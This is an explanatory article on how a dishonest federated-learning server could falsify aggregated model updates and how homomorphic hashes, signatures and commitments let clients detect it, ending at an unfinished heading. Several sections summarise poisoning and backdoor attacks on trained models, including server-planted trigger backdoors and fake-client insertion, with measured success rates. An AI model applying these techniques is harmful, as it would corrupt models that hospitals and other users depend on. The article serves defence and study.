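# How a dishonest server can falsify federated aggregation, and how to detect it

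## Federated aggregation and three ways to falsify its result

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner, or *client* (a phone, a hospital, a bank), trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends out only an *update*, a list of proposed numerical changes to the shared model. A *server*, which much of the literature calls the aggregator, collects the updates and returns their sum or weighted average, called the *aggregate*.

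The term "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016). They had phones in mind, where a keyboard can learn to predict the next word without anyone uploading what they type. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), distinguishes "cross-device" federations, which have up to ten billion phones or sensors that may drop out at any moment, from "cross-silo" federations, such as a consortium of hospitals, which typically have 2 to 100 organisations that mostly stay online.

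The clients keep their records, but they cannot see the server's calculation. McMahan and colleagues conceded at the outset that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". If the server's operator is dishonest, or an intruder controls the machine, clients who see only the final average have very little to compare it with. Work on verifiable federated learning tries to give them a way to check it. Zhang and Yu, in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, define verifiability as one party's ability to prove to the others that it has done its task correctly and without deviation. Here the server is the prover and the clients are the verifiers.

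### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe is federated averaging. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, a long list of parameters *w*.
2. Each chosen client *k* splits its *n<sub>k</sub>* records into small batches. For every batch it moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch, and it may go through its records several times.
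3. The client sends its new parameters, *w<sub>k</sub>*, to the server.
4. The server takes the average of the returned models, weighting each client by its share of the records: *w*<sub>new</sub> = Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) *w<sub>k</sub>*, where *n* is the number of records that the contributing clients hold between them. The next round starts from *w*<sub>new</sub>.

Clients can send either whole models or only the changes, and the result is the same. If client *k*'s update is Δ<sub>k</sub> = *w<sub>k</sub>* − *w*, the new model is the old one plus the weighted average of the Δ<sub>k</sub>. The smaller of the two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues tested has 199,210 parameters, so every client sends that many numbers in every round, and the server averages the clients' lists position by position.

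Suppose five hospitals, A to E, hold the same number of records and send the updates 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3 for one position in the model. The sum is 25, so an honest server returns the mean, 5, and the hospitals continue training from it.

When hospitals hold different numbers of records, the server needs only two sums to compute the average, one of the updates (each multiplied by its client's number of records) and one of the record counts (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*). It never needs any single client's figures. A false value for either sum makes the average wrong.

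### Masks that cancel in the sum

Hospitals have a good reason to hide their updates from the server, because an update can reveal the data it was computed from. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a next-word model for a keyboard. Such a model usually has some parameters that change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list the recently typed words. Their remedy is *secure aggregation*, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update.

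Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The hospital that comes earlier in the alphabet adds the mask to its update, and the later one subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 133 becomes 33 and −25 becomes 75. In this example, the ten masks are AB 31, AC 58, AD 12, AE 77, BC 45, BD 90, BE 23, CD 64, CE 9 and DE 36.

| Hospital | Update | Masks it adds | Masks it subtracts | What it sends |
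|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 178 | 0 | 82 |
| B | 6 | 158 | 31 | 33 |
| C | 5 | 73 | 103 | 75 |
| D | 7 | 36 | 166 | 77 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 145 | 58 |
| Sum | 25 | 445 | 445 | 325, that is 25 |

The server receives 82, 33, 75, 77 and 58. Each of these looks like a random number, and D's 77 says nothing about D's 7 beyond what the final sum gives away. But each mask enters the column once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total comes out at 25. In general, client *u* sends

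*y<sub>u</sub>* = *x<sub>u</sub>* + Σ<sub>v>u</sub> *s<sub>u,v</sub>* − Σ<sub>v<u</sub> *s<sub>v,u</sub>* (mod *R*),

where *x<sub>u</sub>* is its update, *s<sub>u,v</sub>* is the mask it shares with client *v*, and *R* is a number larger than any possible sum. To save traffic, each pair agrees on a short secret seed, and both sides expand it into a mask as long as the update. With 1,024 clients, about a million entries and 16-bit values, a client then sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without any protection.

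A *dropout* is a client's failure to finish a round for an innocent reason, such as a lost connection. Under this scheme, a dropout makes the sum wrong. If D goes silent after the pairs have agreed on their masks, the server adds 82, 33, 75 and 58 and gets 248, which reduces to 48. The other four clients' unmasked values sum to 18. The extra 30 comes from the masks they share with D, which D's message would have cancelled.

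Bonawitz and colleagues solve this problem with secret sharing. Before anyone sends an update, each client splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other client. Any *t* pieces are enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. When D drops out, the server collects *t* pieces of D's secret from the remaining hospitals, uses them to compute the leftover 30, and subtracts it. The number *t*, called the *threshold*, is the smallest number of clients that can complete a round.

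That repair can expose D's value if D's 77 was only slow to arrive. The server has already rebuilt D's masks, so it could remove them from the 77 and read the 7. Each client therefore also adds a personal mask and shares the secret used to generate it in the same way. For any given client, the survivors will help remove either the pairwise masks or the personal one, but not both.

The required threshold depends on *collusion*, meaning secret cooperation between the server and one or more clients. The full protocol, in Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, needs a threshold of more than half of the clients if the server acts alone, and more than two thirds if fewer than a third of the clients may collude with it. For five hospitals, the minimum thresholds are three and four, respectively. With a threshold of four, the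 consortium can tolerate one hospital colluding with the server and also one dropout.

### A hidden update is not a checked total

All of this protects the numbers sent to the server, but nothing comparable protects the result it sends back. The 2016 paper defines correctness as the server learning the right sum *if all parties are honest*, so the definition doesn't cover what a dishonest server announces afterwards. The server can work out 25 and then send the hospitals a different number.

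Hospital A knows only its own update of 4, the four masks it shares with the others, and the mean that the server reports. If the server reports 3.8, A can work out that the other four must have sent 15 between them. They actually sent 21, but A can't tell, because the masks hide their updates. Any mean is consistent with *some* updates from the other hospitals. The five could check the mean by showing each other their updates, but they would then give up the privacy for which they adopted the masks. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) notes that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does not guarantee integrity, so a malicious server can silently omit or tamper with updates.

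The literature classifies servers by how they behave. An *honest-but-curious* (or semi-honest) server "follows the protocol but tries to learn individual client's input", in the wording of *Armadillo* (2025), a secure-aggregation protocol. A *malicious* server, as defined in the survey by Liu and colleagues, can deviate from the protocol at any time and in any way, for instance by sending fraudulent messages. Masks are enough against an honest-but-curious server, and the total needs no checking because the server is assumed to compute it correctly.

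The term "malicious server" doesn't specify what the server is trying to do. The 2016 paper considers a server that lies to clients about who has dropped out, and a stronger one that can also read the private memory of some clients. In both cases, the server is trying to learn clients' updates. The 2017 paper extends the protection to servers and clients that actively deviate from the protocol, but it proves only that honest clients' inputs stay private. It doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, which the team describes as much harder to do when some clients are also hostile. A protocol can therefore be secure against a malicious server in this sense and still leave the hospitals unable to detect a false mean. A security lead reading such a claim has to check whether it covers the privacy of the inputs or the correctness of the result.

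A system can also verify the sum without hiding individual updates from the server. In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the server has to prove each round's sum to the clients but receives every update in the clear, and protection against a curious server is left to later work. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice and explicitly places the aggregator outside its privacy boundary. Other designs aim to provide both protections. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) keeps standard secure aggregation for the updates and adds a separate mechanism for clients to check the result.

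*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) illustrates how much a protocol changes when the server may misbehave. Its protocol, meant for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, has a semi-honest version and an extension for the malicious setting. The extension adds commitments, proof checks, signed evidence of which clients the round includes, and signed acknowledgments. It still assumes that the initial stage, in which clients generate and register their keys, is carried out honestly.

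### Omission, substitution, insertion

The threat model of zkFL lists three things a malicious aggregator might do: abandon the updates of one or several honest clients, create fake updates to replace honest ones, or insert fake updates among the honest ones. More general terms for these are *omission*, leaving out an update that a client did send; *substitution*, replacing a client's update, or the total itself, with another value; and *insertion*, counting an update that no legitimate client sent. On the five hospitals they look like this:

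| What the server does | Total | Clients counted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds honestly | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Omits D's 7 | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Substitutes 1 for D's 7 | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Inserts an invented 11 | 36 | 6 | 6 |

The honest updates run from 3 to 7, and all three false means fall within that range. A hospital that checked only whether the reported mean seemed reasonable would accept all three.

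Checking the number of contributors helps a little. Omission lowers it from five to four and insertion raises it to six, so a hospital that knows exactly how many clients contributed would notice either change. Substitution leaves the count at five, because the server replaces the 7 with a 1. The count also normally comes from the server, which can falsify it along with the total.

Most of the other misdeeds mentioned in papers in the field fit under these headings. Lesaignoux and colleagues include re-weighting, and *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) mentions servers that assign skewed weights to particular clients. Halving the weight of D's 7 gives the same total, 21.5, as replacing it with 3.5, so re-weighting is a form of substitution. Counting B's 6 twice is an insertion, since B sent it once.

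A hospital can also send a false update of its own, which is called poisoning. This is different from the server falsifying the result, because a server that faithfully adds a poisoned update to four good ones has still computed the sum correctly.

Qin and colleagues argue that a server may have an incentive to cheat, because banks and hospitals often hire an outside company to run the aggregation, and that company has no long-term stake in the model. It might skip updates to save computing, or spoil some to favour one member over its rivals. The saving is doubtful when clients mask their updates. In the 2017 prototype of secure aggregation, with 500 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server needed about 2 seconds when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out after sharing their keys, and 143 seconds when 30% did. The server spent most of the extra time regenerating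 the missing clients' masks. Declaring a hospital absent at that stage would add to the server's work, so sabotage seems the more serious worry.

Kasyap and colleagues add the case of a compromised server that colludes with hostile clients and favors their updates. Wang and colleagues describe a server that simulates many fake client devices, known as a Sybil attack, which amounts to large-scale insertion.

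### What a check promises

A test of the aggregate needs both completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that the test always accepts an honest server's correct result, so if the server adds properly and reports 25, no hospital raises an alarm. *Soundness* means that the test rejects a false result except with negligible probability, a chance too small for an attacker with realistic computing power to exploit. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a test can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

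Soundness is relative to a statement, so the wording of that statement matters. Suppose the server discards the 7 that D sent, reports 18, and names A, B, C and E as the contributors. The statement "18 is the sum of what these four sent" is true, so a sound test of it will accept. Lesaignoux and colleagues prevent this by requiring the output to match the published procedure applied to the "complete finalized set of validly authenticated inputs" for the round. "Complete" rules out omitted inputs, and "validly authenticated" rules out invented ones. "Finalized" assumes that somebody closes the list of inputs and that the server cannot quietly reopen it.

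Three cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every scheme that tries to meet such a definition.

A *commitment* is a value that fixes a secret without revealing it and lets others check the secret once its owner reveals it. Hospital D can publish a commitment to its 7 before the server announces anything. Nobody can read the 7 from the commitment (a property called hiding), and D cannot later claim that it committed to an 8 (a property called binding).

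A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature provides evidence of where a message came from and evidence that nobody has altered it, and it prevents the signer from disowning the message later. It does not keep the message secret. If D signs its masked update, the server cannot pass off some other number as D's.

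A signature identifies a client only if the key that verifies it is known to belong to that client. A *public-key infrastructure* is a trusted register that ties each client to its key. NIST describes it as a framework for issuing, maintaining and revoking the certificates that hold such keys. The 2017 protocol uses one to stop the server from simulating an arbitrary number of clients. The 2016 version did without one because phones have no easy way to authenticate each other, and the team accepted that the server could then place itself between two clients and impersonate each to the other. That risk may be unavoidable for phones, but five hospitals that already know one another can exchange keys at a meeting.

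### Four questions for a protocol

Someone who has to judge a reported aggregate can put four questions to the protocol behind it, in this order.

A server can report the wrong total for the clients it names. For example, it might name all five hospitals and report 19 when their updates sum to 25. The check is arithmetic, but it is difficult to do without opening the updates.

The hospitals also need to check whether the server left anyone out. The report of 18 from A, B, C and E passes the arithmetic test but fails this one because D is missing. To check this, the hospitals need a record, which the server cannot edit, of who sent an update. Even if the record shows that D took part, the server can claim that D's connection failed before its update arrived, and an outside observer cannot tell the omission from a dropout.

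A server can falsify the result by inventing a participant. Suppose it reports a total of 36 from six hospitals, but the sixth, F, is invented, along with its update of 11. The total is correct for the six names, and none of the five real hospitals is missing. F can be detected only by checking the names against a register of legitimate members that the server does not control.

Verification schemes differ greatly in whom the hospitals have to trust. Zhang and Yu found that several rely on a third party to distribute the initial keys. This party must be honest and collude with no one, which they consider a strong assumption because such a party may not exist. In another scheme they review, one of the clients generates the keys. That works only if the clients are honest and the server colludes with none of them, and in one variant the server picks that client. The hospitals' security lead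 therefore needs to know who makes the keys, who keeps the register, and how many members would have to collude with the server before it could pass off a 19 as a 25.

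## How much damage a falsified aggregate does

The harm from a falsified aggregate ranges from nothing measurable to a useless model. Researchers have measured it for omission, insertion and substitution, almost always by simulating a federation on a public dataset. The results depend heavily on whose data the manipulation affects and on the attacker's goal.

### Leaving out a few clients

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative experiment on omission. It simulated an adversary outside the server that controls part of the network, for instance through a compromised router, and can block the traffic of chosen clients. In the realistic version, the traffic is encrypted, so the adversary sees which clients take part in a round but can't read what they send. It also joins as an ordinary client, so it receives every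 new global model.

The team used three public datasets: EMNIST (handwritten digits, 100 clients), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing, 60 clients) and DBPedia-14 (articles in 14 categories such as "Company" and "Animal", 60 clients). In each round the server averaged the updates of ten randomly chosen clients. One category was the target, and in the runs below only 15 clients had examples of it. The adversary watched for 30 rounds to infer which clients those were, then blocked 5, 10 or 15 clients for the rest of training. The table gives the final accuracy on the target category, averaged over four runs.

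| Dataset | Clients the adversary blocks | None | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | Those it inferred | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DBPedia | Random ones | 53% | 54% | 47% | 45% |
| FashionMNIST | Those it inferred | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | Random ones | 55% | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| EMNIST | Those it inferred | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| EMNIST | Known holders, from the first round | 80% | 66% | 40% | 0% |

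On DBPedia, losing five well-chosen clients out of 60 removed nearly all of the model's accuracy on the target category, while losing five random ones had no effect. The attack was weaker on EMNIST because the adversary identified fewer of the clients that held the category's data. After 30 rounds it had found fewer than 5 of the 15 on average, compared with 10 on DBPedia. When the researchers told it which clients held the data, accuracy on the category collapsed on EMNIST too.

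Much of this carries over to a dishonest server. Severi and colleagues point out that under secure aggregation the server has the same information as their network adversary, which is who took part and what the new total is. Masks therefore don't stop it from inferring which clients matter to a given group. A server that receives unmasked updates can do better. With unencrypted traffic, the adversary identified all 15 holders on DBPedia within 20 rounds. In a hospital consortium there may be nothing to infer, since everyone knows which member is the children's hospital, so the "known holders" row is probably the better guide there.

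The size of the effect carries over less well. These federations sampled ten clients a round from 60 or 100, whereas five hospitals would normally all take part in every round, so leaving one out removes a fifth of the updates. The direction of the effect is clear enough, though, since the damage was greater for categories that fewer clients held. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, gives a healthcare example of the same effect, without measurements, in which losing the clients that represent a minority population could leave a model that works badly for that population.

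The defence that Severi and colleagues propose doesn't help clients who distrust the server, because the server runs it. The server works out which clients help the target category and samples them twice as often. In a longer DBPedia run under secure aggregation, this raised one category from 12% to 81%, above the 54% it had reached with no attack.

A smaller study shows the same unevenness between clients. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulated ten radio sensors that learn together to tell two kinds of signal apart, with 94.4% accuracy when nobody interferes. They then jammed one sensor's uploads in every round, which amounts to omitting its update. Accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 94.4% when they jammed any one of eight sensors, but fell to 85.5% and 84.8% for the other two, whose own models were by far the worst. Their explanation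 is that a client whose model does badly on everyone's data probably holds unusual data that no other client can supply.

They also jammed the other direction, so that one sensor never received the new global model and kept training from its own old one. In the worst case accuracy was 63.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common signals. Here, jamming the sensor with the best model did the most damage. A consortium therefore needs to protect the delivery of the global model as well as its calculation.

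### Why average accuracy is a poor alarm

In experiments by Severi and colleagues, damage on this scale mostly didn't show up in the model's test score. Across their settings, the targeted omissions lowered overall accuracy by 3.88% on average with plain traffic and by 1% with encrypted traffic.

If a group makes up a share *s* of the test cases, and accuracy on that group falls by *d* points while everything else stays the same, overall accuracy falls by *s* × *d*. DBPedia has 14 categories of equal size. In one run, accuracy on the target category fell 42 points, from 54% to 12%, so overall accuracy should have dropped by 42/14 = 3 points, and it did fall from 94% to 91%. For a condition that affects 1% of a hospital's test patients, a fall from 90% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.9 points, which looks like ordinary variation between training runs.

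Testing each group separately fixes this only for groups that somebody thought to test. It doesn't help against a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An ordinary test set contains no triggered inputs, so *s* is zero and the score can stay the same however badly the model behaves on them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that a single participant could replace the joint model with one that was equally accurate at its main task but behaved as the attacker wanted on a chosen subtask. *CARVY-FL* (2026) still takes this kind of backdoor as its primary threat because the model keeps its normal accuracy.

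### Inventing clients

Most measurements of insertion come from work on poisoning, where an outsider enrols fake clients and the server is honest. Cao and Gong (2022) explained in *MPAF* that an attacker would prefer fake clients to hijacked devices because hijacking a phone means getting past its security software or paying for access to an infected one, while free emulators let one computer pose as many phones.

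In experiments with 1,000 simulated genuine clients, adding ten fake clients (1% of the genuine number) reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing on all three datasets. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far a single update can move the result. For the five hospitals whose honest mean is 5, an invented sixth update of 65 would raise the mean to 15.

Servers can use more robust aggregation rules, such as the *trimmed mean*, which discards the largest and smallest values at each position before averaging. On a dataset of shopping records, Cao and Gong found that 10% fake clients still reduced the accuracy of a model trained this way by 32%, and 25% fake clients reduced it by 49%. Later results were worse. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones and tested five datasets with nine aggregation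 methods, eight of them designed to resist or detect attacks. The error rate rose by between 15.84 and 90.67 points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model ended up about as good as random guessing, or worse.

More recent figures concern malicious clients generally. *XFED* (2026) covers a federation of 10,000 clients, 1% of which take part in each round. Under SignGuard, a rule meant to filter out malicious updates, the paper's measure of harm ("attack impact") was 22.47 when 5% of clients were malicious and 73.22 when 20% were, which left the model nearly unusable. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) covers attackers who wanted a less conspicuous effect. Between 4% and 40% of clients were malicious, and each ran at least five fake nodes. Adding malicious clients or fake nodes improved the model's performance on the attacker's chosen task, while accuracy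 on the main task fell only modestly.

Numbers like these may well overstate the danger. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran well-known poisoning attacks under more realistic conditions. Several that had looked reliable lost their effect or visibly damaged normal accuracy. One reason is that many experiments assume a fixed number of attackers gets into every round, even when clients are selected at random. By the paper's calculation, if ten of 100 clients are drawn at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round.

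That objection applies to an outsider, but less to one who can easily enrol fake clients. Cao and Gong varied the share of clients drawn per round from 1% to 100% and saw little difference. The objection hardly applies to a dishonest server, which chooses the clients itself. Such a server also has no reason to use defences that would filter out the clients it invents, so the figures for plain averaging come closest to this case. Those figures are also relevant to an honest server that uses secure aggregation, because it can't inspect individual updates for anomalies without breaking the privacy that the masks provide.

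How much a consortium should worry about insertion therefore depends on enrolment. In a phone app that anyone can install, clients are easy to invent, and 1% can be enough. Five hospitals that know each other by name have much less reason to worry.

### Altering the model itself

A server can change the result without using any clients, real or invented. In *DABS*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when the server edits the finished global model directly. Their 100 clients, ten per round, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The malicious server planted a backdoor triggered by a white patch in the picture, using none of the clients' data.

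The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on normal images fell by 0.42% when the clients had similar data and by 0.17% when their data differed. With a physical logo as the trigger instead of a patch, the success rates were 99.76% and 99.86%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.3%.

The same paper compares the server with a malicious client. One client that poisoned its own training data in every round could match the server's success rate when data was similar across clients, though it reduced accuracy four times as much. When data differed, the client's backdoor worked only 0.02% of the time and normal accuracy dropped by 5.98%. Averaging with honest updates dilutes a single client's changes, but the server makes its changes after the averaging, so they aren't diluted. Detection is also harder when data differs, because accuracy then varies from round to round even without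 an attack, and a loss of 0.17% is too small to stand out.

This result comes from one model on one dataset, and the edit might damage a different network more. Still, of the three manipulations, substitution gives the server the most control over the outcome, and it works in a federation of any size or kind. A manipulated global model can also expose the clients' data, because what clients send back depends on the model they received.

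### What a dishonest server would want

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who propose the *VFL* verification scheme for industrial devices, name three motives for a server to cheat. It may cut the aggregation short to save computation, forge the result to influence the model, or return crafted results that lead participants to reveal more about their data. Kasyap and colleagues add that a server can learn something just by observing which updates a round includes. A server might influence the model for commercial reasons, as with the contractor who favours one member, or for political ones. Severi and colleagues give the example of degrading a word-prediction model for a country's minority language.

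The measurements suggest that some of these motives are much more dangerous than others. A server that skips updates only to save work has no reason to target particular clients, and random omission did little harm. On DBPedia, blocking 15 of 60 clients at random lowered the target category's score by 8 points, and blocking five didn't lower it at all. The clients would be paying for a service they didn't get, which is more a breach of contract than a medical risk.

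A server that wants to hurt a particular member or patient group is much more dangerous, because it can pick the few updates that matter. Omitting updates works best when one or two members hold nearly all the relevant cases, as with a rare disease treated at a single centre. If every hospital sees a similar mix of patients, leaving one out achieves little, and the server would have to alter values instead.

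There appears to be no public record of an operator falsifying the aggregate of a working federation, and the damage figures all come from simulations. Federated learning is in production use, however, and Cao and Gong mention Google's phone keyboard, a drug-discovery project among large pharmaceutical companies, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because few federations would notice one. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated-learning platforms from industry and universities and found no stated security guarantee for 11 of them. The other three offer rules such as Krum, which limit the influence of outlying updates, but the server applies those rules, so a dishonest server could skip them.

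## Checking the total with hashes that can be combined

Hospitals that can't see each other's updates can still check a total if each publishes a short value that depends on its update, usually a *hash*. A hash has a fixed length, and anyone can compute it from a piece of data by a public rule, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find a second piece of data with the same hash. The check needs a *homomorphic hash*, which allows the hashes of several updates to be combined into the hash of their sum. For example, the homomorphic hashes of 4 and 6 combine into the hash of 10, while the ordinary hashes of these numbers have no useful relation.

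A small version of this check works for the five hospitals. To hash a number *x*, compute 2<sup>x</sup>, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. Hospital D's number is 7, and 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, so its hash is 27. The other hashes are 16 (A), 64 (B), 32 (C) and 8 (E). Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the product of the five hashes, divided by 101, must leave the hash of the sum as its remainder. That remainder is 10. If the server reports 25, each hospital computes the hash of 25, gets 10 and accepts. If the server reports 19, the hospitals get 98 and reject it.

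The hospitals can trust this result only if they can trust the list of hashes. In most designs the hashes travel through the server, which could swap D's 27 for a 2. The product would then be 98, which is what a total of 19 requires. So each hospital signs its hash, and the signature should also cover the round number. In *SoK*, a review of verification schemes for federations of organisations, Korneev and Ramon (2024) warn that in two schemes built on combined signatures, a server could pass the check by adding up values that clients had signed in earlier rounds.

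Signatures don't reveal a missing hash. If the server drops both D's update and D's hash and reports 18, the product of the four remaining hashes and 2<sup>18</sup> both leave a remainder of 49. The check passes because 18 is the correct total for the four hospitals on the list.

### Long updates and large groups

Dividing by 101 allows only 100 different hashes, and 2<sup>100</sup> leaves a remainder of 1, so totals of 25 and 125 have the same hash. Real schemes replace the remainders with a much larger *group*, a set of values that can be multiplied together in a similar way. The number of values is a prime too large for anyone to try them all.

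They also hash the whole update at once. Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024), in *PriVeriFL*, give the standard formula. For an update with entries *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>d</sub>*, the hash is

*H*(*x*) = *g*<sub>1</sub><sup>x<sub>1</sub></sup> · *g*<sub>2</sub><sup>x<sub>2</sub></sup> · … · *g<sub>d</sub>*<sup>x<sub>d</sub></sup>,

where the *g*'s are different public elements of the group, one for each position. The result is a single group element whether the model has ten parameters or ten million.

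A hash is much shorter than the list it represents, so some different updates must share a hash. The check relies on *collision resistance*, which means that nobody can find such a pair in practice. Formally, an attacker receives honestly generated public elements and tries to produce two different lists with the same hash. The hash is collision-resistant if every attacker with realistic computing power succeeds with only negligible probability. For the formula above, this follows from the difficulty of the *discrete logarithm* problem, which is to find *x* given *g* and *g<sup>x</sup>* in a large group.

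Suppose that in the small example the public elements for two positions were 2 and 8. Since 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>, the updates (5, 2) and (8, 1) both hash to 2<sup>11</sup>, which leaves 28. Anyone who knows a relation like this between the public elements can produce collisions at will, so whoever chooses the elements mustn't know one. Korneev and Ramon therefore list VeriFL, discussed below, as needing a common reference string, public parameters that everyone has to trust. In PriVeriFL a certification authority generates these parameters. A consortium can avoid this need for trust by deriving the elements from a public text with an ordinary hash function, so that nobody picks them.

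### From VerifyNet to VeriFL

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) described *VerifyNet* as the first framework for federated learning that both hides the updates and lets clients verify the total. The clients mask their updates twice, much as in the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. According to Korneev and Ramon, each client also sends five extra values with its update. The server adds these up as well and returns the sums as a proof. The clients check the proof with a homomorphic hash and a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

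Xu and colleagues claim that forging the proof requires solving an NP-hard problem. Schemes of this type usually can't support so strong a claim, because they generally rest on relatives of the discrete logarithm problem, which have no known efficient solution but have not been shown to be NP-hard. A later paper, *VerSA*, includes an attack that recovers clients' models through the verification mechanism of an earlier scheme of this kind.

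VerifyNet's more obvious problem was its overhead. Its hash uses bilinear pairings, a slow operation on elliptic curves. Zhang and Yu note that clients must compute them for each entry of the update, so the time grows in proportion to the model's size. Each client also sends five extra values per parameter, which would come to about a million per round for the 199,210-parameter digit network.

*VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) removed the extra traffic by hashing the entire update to one value. Each client's verification traffic grows with the number of clients, *N*, but doesn't depend on the number of parameters, *d*. In the five-hospital federation, each hospital receives four short hashes and some signatures, however large the model is. The computation still grows with *N* + *d*, because hashing an update takes one exponentiation per parameter.

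In the original design, clients exchange only commitments to their hashes during aggregation and reveal the hashes in a separate verification phase. Otherwise, a client working with the server could wait for everyone else's hashes and then choose its own to fit a false total.

How much the saving matters depends on the federation. Guo and colleagues had clients with limited bandwidth in mind. Korneev and Ramon point out that every client has to send its whole update anyway, so extra traffic proportional to the model's size only multiplies the total traffic by a constant. For five hospitals with good connections, the time spent computing pairings is likely to be a bigger problem than the traffic from VerifyNet's million extra numbers.

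Homomorphic hashing is still used in LC-VPFL, a design that combines it with secret sharing and masks (*Verifiable private federated learning achieving low communication*, 2026). In *SealAgg*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to adding a separate layer of hashes, commitments or proofs to secure aggregation, because clients then have to stay online longer or do work that grows with the model's size.

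### Checking several rounds at once

Guo and colleagues noticed that training repeats the same calculation every round, so a client can put off part of that work and check many totals with a single long hash.

Suppose the honest totals in two rounds are 25 and 30, with combined hashes of 10 and 17. The server reports 24 and 31. The two errors cancel, so a client that simply added the reports would get the correct sum, 55, and the hash of 55 would match the product of the two combined hashes (both give 69).

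To prevent this, the client picks a random multiplier for each round after the server has reported all the totals. With multipliers 3 and 8, the reports combine to 3 × 24 + 8 × 31 = 320, and 2<sup>320</sup> leaves a remainder of 95. The client also raises each round's combined hash to the power of that round's multiplier and multiplies the results, and 10<sup>3</sup> × 17<sup>8</sup> leaves a remainder of 44. The values differ, so the client rejects the batch. The false totals would have passed only if the two multipliers had been equal, which has a 1 in 100 chance here and a negligible chance in a group of realistic size.

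Korneev and Ramon think the trick would work for any scheme in this family. The saving is limited, though, because each client still hashes its own contribution in every round, at least in the current version of VeriFL. Ten rounds therefore take eleven long hashes instead of twenty. Checking less often also delays detection. If the hospitals check every ten rounds and the server falsifies the first total, they train from a false model for nine more rounds, then have to go back through the individual rounds to find out which total was wrong.

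### When a client disappears before the check

A client can send its update and lose its connection before revealing its hash. The total includes its update, so the remaining clients can't finish the check without the missing hash. Earlier schemes use secret sharing to rebuild the missing hashes one client at a time. The server's work on this can grow with the square of the number of clients.

Buyukates, So and colleagues (2024) designed LightVeriFL to recover the product of all the missing hashes in one step, since the check doesn't need the individual hashes. If D and E both drop out, the survivors need only 14, the remainder of 27 × 8. Multiplying the hashes of A, B and C by 14 gives 10 again. In LightVeriFL the clients mask their hashes as well as their updates, so that the survivors can help the server rebuild the combined value directly. LightVeriFL also keeps its hashes and commitments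 at a constant length and can check several rounds together, as VeriFL does. Buyukates and colleagues report a much shorter total verification time.

The gain should be largest in federations with many clients that often drop out. With five hospitals that seldom lose their connection, rebuilding one or two hashes separately takes very little work.

### What the hash gives away

In the small example, D's hash of 27 can only come from 7, so publishing it reveals the update that the masks were meant to hide. A large group prevents anyone from calculating an update from its hash. But if the update has only a few possible values, anyone who knows them can hash each one and see which matches, because the hash involves no randomness.

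VeriFL had this flaw. Guo reported it himself in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”* (2022), crediting Jinhyun So, one of LightVeriFL's designers, with helping to spot it in May 2022. The original protocol's commitments keep the hashes hidden during aggregation, but clients must later reveal the hashes so that the others can check the total.

The failed assumption was in the privacy proof, which has to show that everything an attacker sees could have come from a simulator that knows the total but none of the honest clients' updates. No such simulator can produce convincing hashes, because each real hash depends on a real update. This flaw affects confidentiality, but the hashes still expose a false total.

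The practical risk depends on how easily an update can be guessed. An update with hundreds of thousands of entries, each shaped by many patient records, is hard to guess. A federation that only adds up a few small counts, such as weekly new cases of a rare disease, is much more exposed.

### Commit, publish, unmask

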